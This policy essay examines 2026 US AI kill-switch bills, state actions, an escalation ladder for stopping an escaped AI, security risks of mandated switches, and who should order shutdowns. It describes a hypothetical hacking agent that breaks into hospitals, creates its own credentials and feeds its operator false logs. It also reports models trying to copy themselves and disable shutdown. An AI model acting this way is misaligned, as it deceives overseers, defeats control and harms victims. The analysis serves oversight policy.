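On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to get the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to give advanced models a kill switch but leave the decision to use it with the companies, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. That bill would also require developers to install an emergency switch.

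Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

Paul's question is fair to ask of any bill that covers "advanced AI" in general. It is less of a problem for Lieu's bill, whose thresholds would leave out a small company's prescription checker, so the doctors wouldn't have to build a switch. But if the checker runs on a frontier model, an order against that model would stop the checker too.

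One objection was enough to block the request, so the block is little evidence of how many senators support a kill switch. Kennedy saw "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In the same week, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as "essentially shut". Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had one on safety, but senators expected none of the proposals to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

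The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Voters seem more supportive than senators. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The result doesn't show who they think should be allowed to use that ability, which is where Lieu and Kennedy differ.

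On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order intended to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, includes the order in its list of proposals. On 21 September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suggested that her state could consider kill switches next, Clark (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*. The TERMINATOR Act is a bill that would extend the AI safeguards due to take effect in New York in January.

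### Who can actually stop a model

A legal order to shut down an AI works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. They set out six possible responses in order of escalation, with the government or a company moving to the next when one fails.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
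|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, compromised or out of reach |
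| 5 | Force networks to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the AI is also running abroad |

The Kill Switch Act works mainly on the third rung. Colgan and colleagues imagine a case where that isn't enough. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It shows the company false logs, so the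 company sees nothing wrong in its own monitoring.

The Act would do little here. The developer might earn enough to be covered, but it can't stop an agent running on somebody else's equipment. The company that could stop the agent would probably earn less from it than the $500 million threshold. CISA could lower the threshold in its yearly update, but it would have to do so before the incident, and a lower threshold would cover many more companies that pose no danger.

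The scenario is invented and requires many things to go wrong. The upper rungs can fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. All four would hardly ever happen together if they were independent, but Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would be trying to cause them, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

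The remaining option is to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently do this quickly and legally to stop an escaped AI. Finding the right building might also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the AI could be in many more places, which are smaller and less conspicuous. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power. A site with two days of fuel would keep an AI running for two more days, unless someone also went in and switched off the generators.

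Cutting the power to a shared data centre to stop an agent also cuts off the other customers there, some of whom may be handling emergency calls. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard the grid as at best a weak fallback, and think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. They also accept that none of these measures works against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

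That exception may be a large one. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. These attempts don't show that a model would succeed, and a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware that most computers lack. But each improvement in efficiency increases the number of places it could run. An order sent in the first hour is much more useful than one sent a week later, which is the best argument for settling the legal questions in advance.

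In an explainer for CSET, Feldgoise and colleagues are more optimistic that an intervention can be narrowly targeted. They call whoever has technical control at a given point the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. At each level, from the chips to the network, the intervention owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

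This doesn't really contradict the ladder. A data-centre operator can cut off a single chip, but a utility can't, because it supplies the whole data centre as one customer. The company closest to the equipment is therefore often the one that can take the narrowest useful action, and the government is better off going to that company than to the utility.

To do so, somebody has to find out where the incident comes from, what action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the answers depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, several companies may have to act together.

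The Kill Switch Act helps with only part of this. It requires large developers to be able to act and CISA to check the result, but it does not assign anyone to keep a list of data centres, cloud companies and networks, with a person at each who can be reached at night. Such a list would cost little compared with a shutdown, and the companies could also use it to check that a caller was from the government.

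### Whether a mandated switch would be a back door

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, opposed proposals to guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. One of the fifteen was Ross Anderson, who had warned about the off switch in British electricity meters. The paper argued that building in such access makes a system more complicated and so harder to secure. Whoever keeps the keys also becomes a target, because a thief who gets them can read everything the police can.

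The same objection applies to a kill switch that the government operates itself. If an official in Washington could stop every frontier model from a terminal, a foreign intelligence service would try hard to gain access to it. The service could then cut off millions of users at a moment of its choosing, such as the start of a war. Developers would also have to maintain a connection that overrides their own staff, and any flaw in it would affect every company's models at once.

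A government can order a company to stop a model without having a remote switch, as California does with driverless fleets. The AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach by requiring the company to maintain the ability to stop its model and letting the Secretary order the company to use it. An impostor would have to deceive people who know the system and can call back to check the order, and someone who broke into CISA's computers would have no direct way to stop the model from there.

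This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection, because the company's own switch is still a target. Developers must already be able to turn off their servers, so some of the danger exists without the Act. But requiring a fast, complete shutdown may lead them to put many separate controls behind a single command, which would then be all an insider or intruder needed. A company can reduce the risk by requiring two people for a complete shutdown and letting one person suspend an account.

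Under the audit provision, CISA may verify a shutdown through telemetry, and the simplest way to do that would be a permanent data link from each company. A link that only sends data out can't stop a model, but it would give CISA sensitive information about every developer, and a later rule could require the link to carry commands back. It would be safer for the company to hand over the records after each order.

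Mandating a stop command is also less dangerous than mandating police access to encrypted messages, so the security objection to it is weaker. If somebody secretly uses a police key, the victims may never find out, and nobody can make the messages private again. A false shutdown is obvious within minutes, and the company can restart the model because it has to preserve the weights. But even a few hours' interruption does more harm as more hospitals and utilities come to depend on the same few models.

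### Who should be allowed to give the order

The most obvious person to misuse a government kill switch is a genuine Secretary with a political motive, not an impostor. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the "catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Later administrations would inherit that power, so supporters of the bill should ask whether they would trust the politician they like least with it.

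An administration could order a model shut down because its developer had criticised the president or refused a contract. The broad definition of a covered incident would make such an order easier to justify, since most complex models have at some time done something nobody intended. Threatening an order might work even better, because if the company gave in, there would be no order for a court to review and nothing to report to Congress.

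The Act limits the government to proportionate action, requires a report to Congress and gives a right to go to court. These protections are real, but they all operate after the model has stopped. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say lawmakers' plans leave it "dangerously unclear" who can trigger a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

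Kennedy would leave the decision to the developer. The developer knows its model best, can act fastest and has no political opponents to punish. Its staff would probably stop a model that was attacking other companies, if only to limit lawsuits. They would be slower if the evidence was doubtful and the model earned $137 million a day, as it does for the company that earns $50 billion a year. The harm would fall largely on other people, as it would have with the meter switch, so the developer has reason to wait longer than the public would want. The developer may also find out later than others if the AI is falsifying its monitoring data.

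Supporters of the bill reply that a switch is good for business. In the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. That is plausible if only the developer controls the switch. A power plant operator might be less willing to use a model that officials can also order shut down, and would want to know how much warning to expect.

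Even under a government order, the developer still has to carry out the shutdown. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven private companies. The government's formal power therefore doesn't remove the problem of an unwilling developer, though fines and court action reduce it.

States could hold the power instead of the federal government, or alongside it. If several governments held it, others could act when one administration ignored a danger because the developer was a political ally. But an unjustified order would also be more likely. If each of the 50 states independently had a 1% chance a year of issuing one, the chance that at least one state did so would be about 40%. An unjustified order would matter much less if a state could suspend a model only for users within its borders. A suspension limited in this way would protect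 those users from a defective model, but it would hardly slow down an agent that was breaking into computers elsewhere.

A judge is the most independent of the possible holders. Courts already hear both sides and give reasons, and a company can confirm that an order is real by calling the clerk's office. Judges also issue urgent orders, sometimes within a day, but a day may be too long when an agent is creating new credentials every hour. A judge would also depend on expert witnesses who disagree about what the model is doing.

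The Secretary could order a stop that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. A Secretary acting in bad faith could still do three days of damage, but would have to defend the decision in court almost immediately, with the company present. In a real emergency, three days is enough to stop the model and gather evidence. This arrangement would also give the Act's orders an end date, which they now lack, and would require the government to go to court instead of the company that has lost its model.
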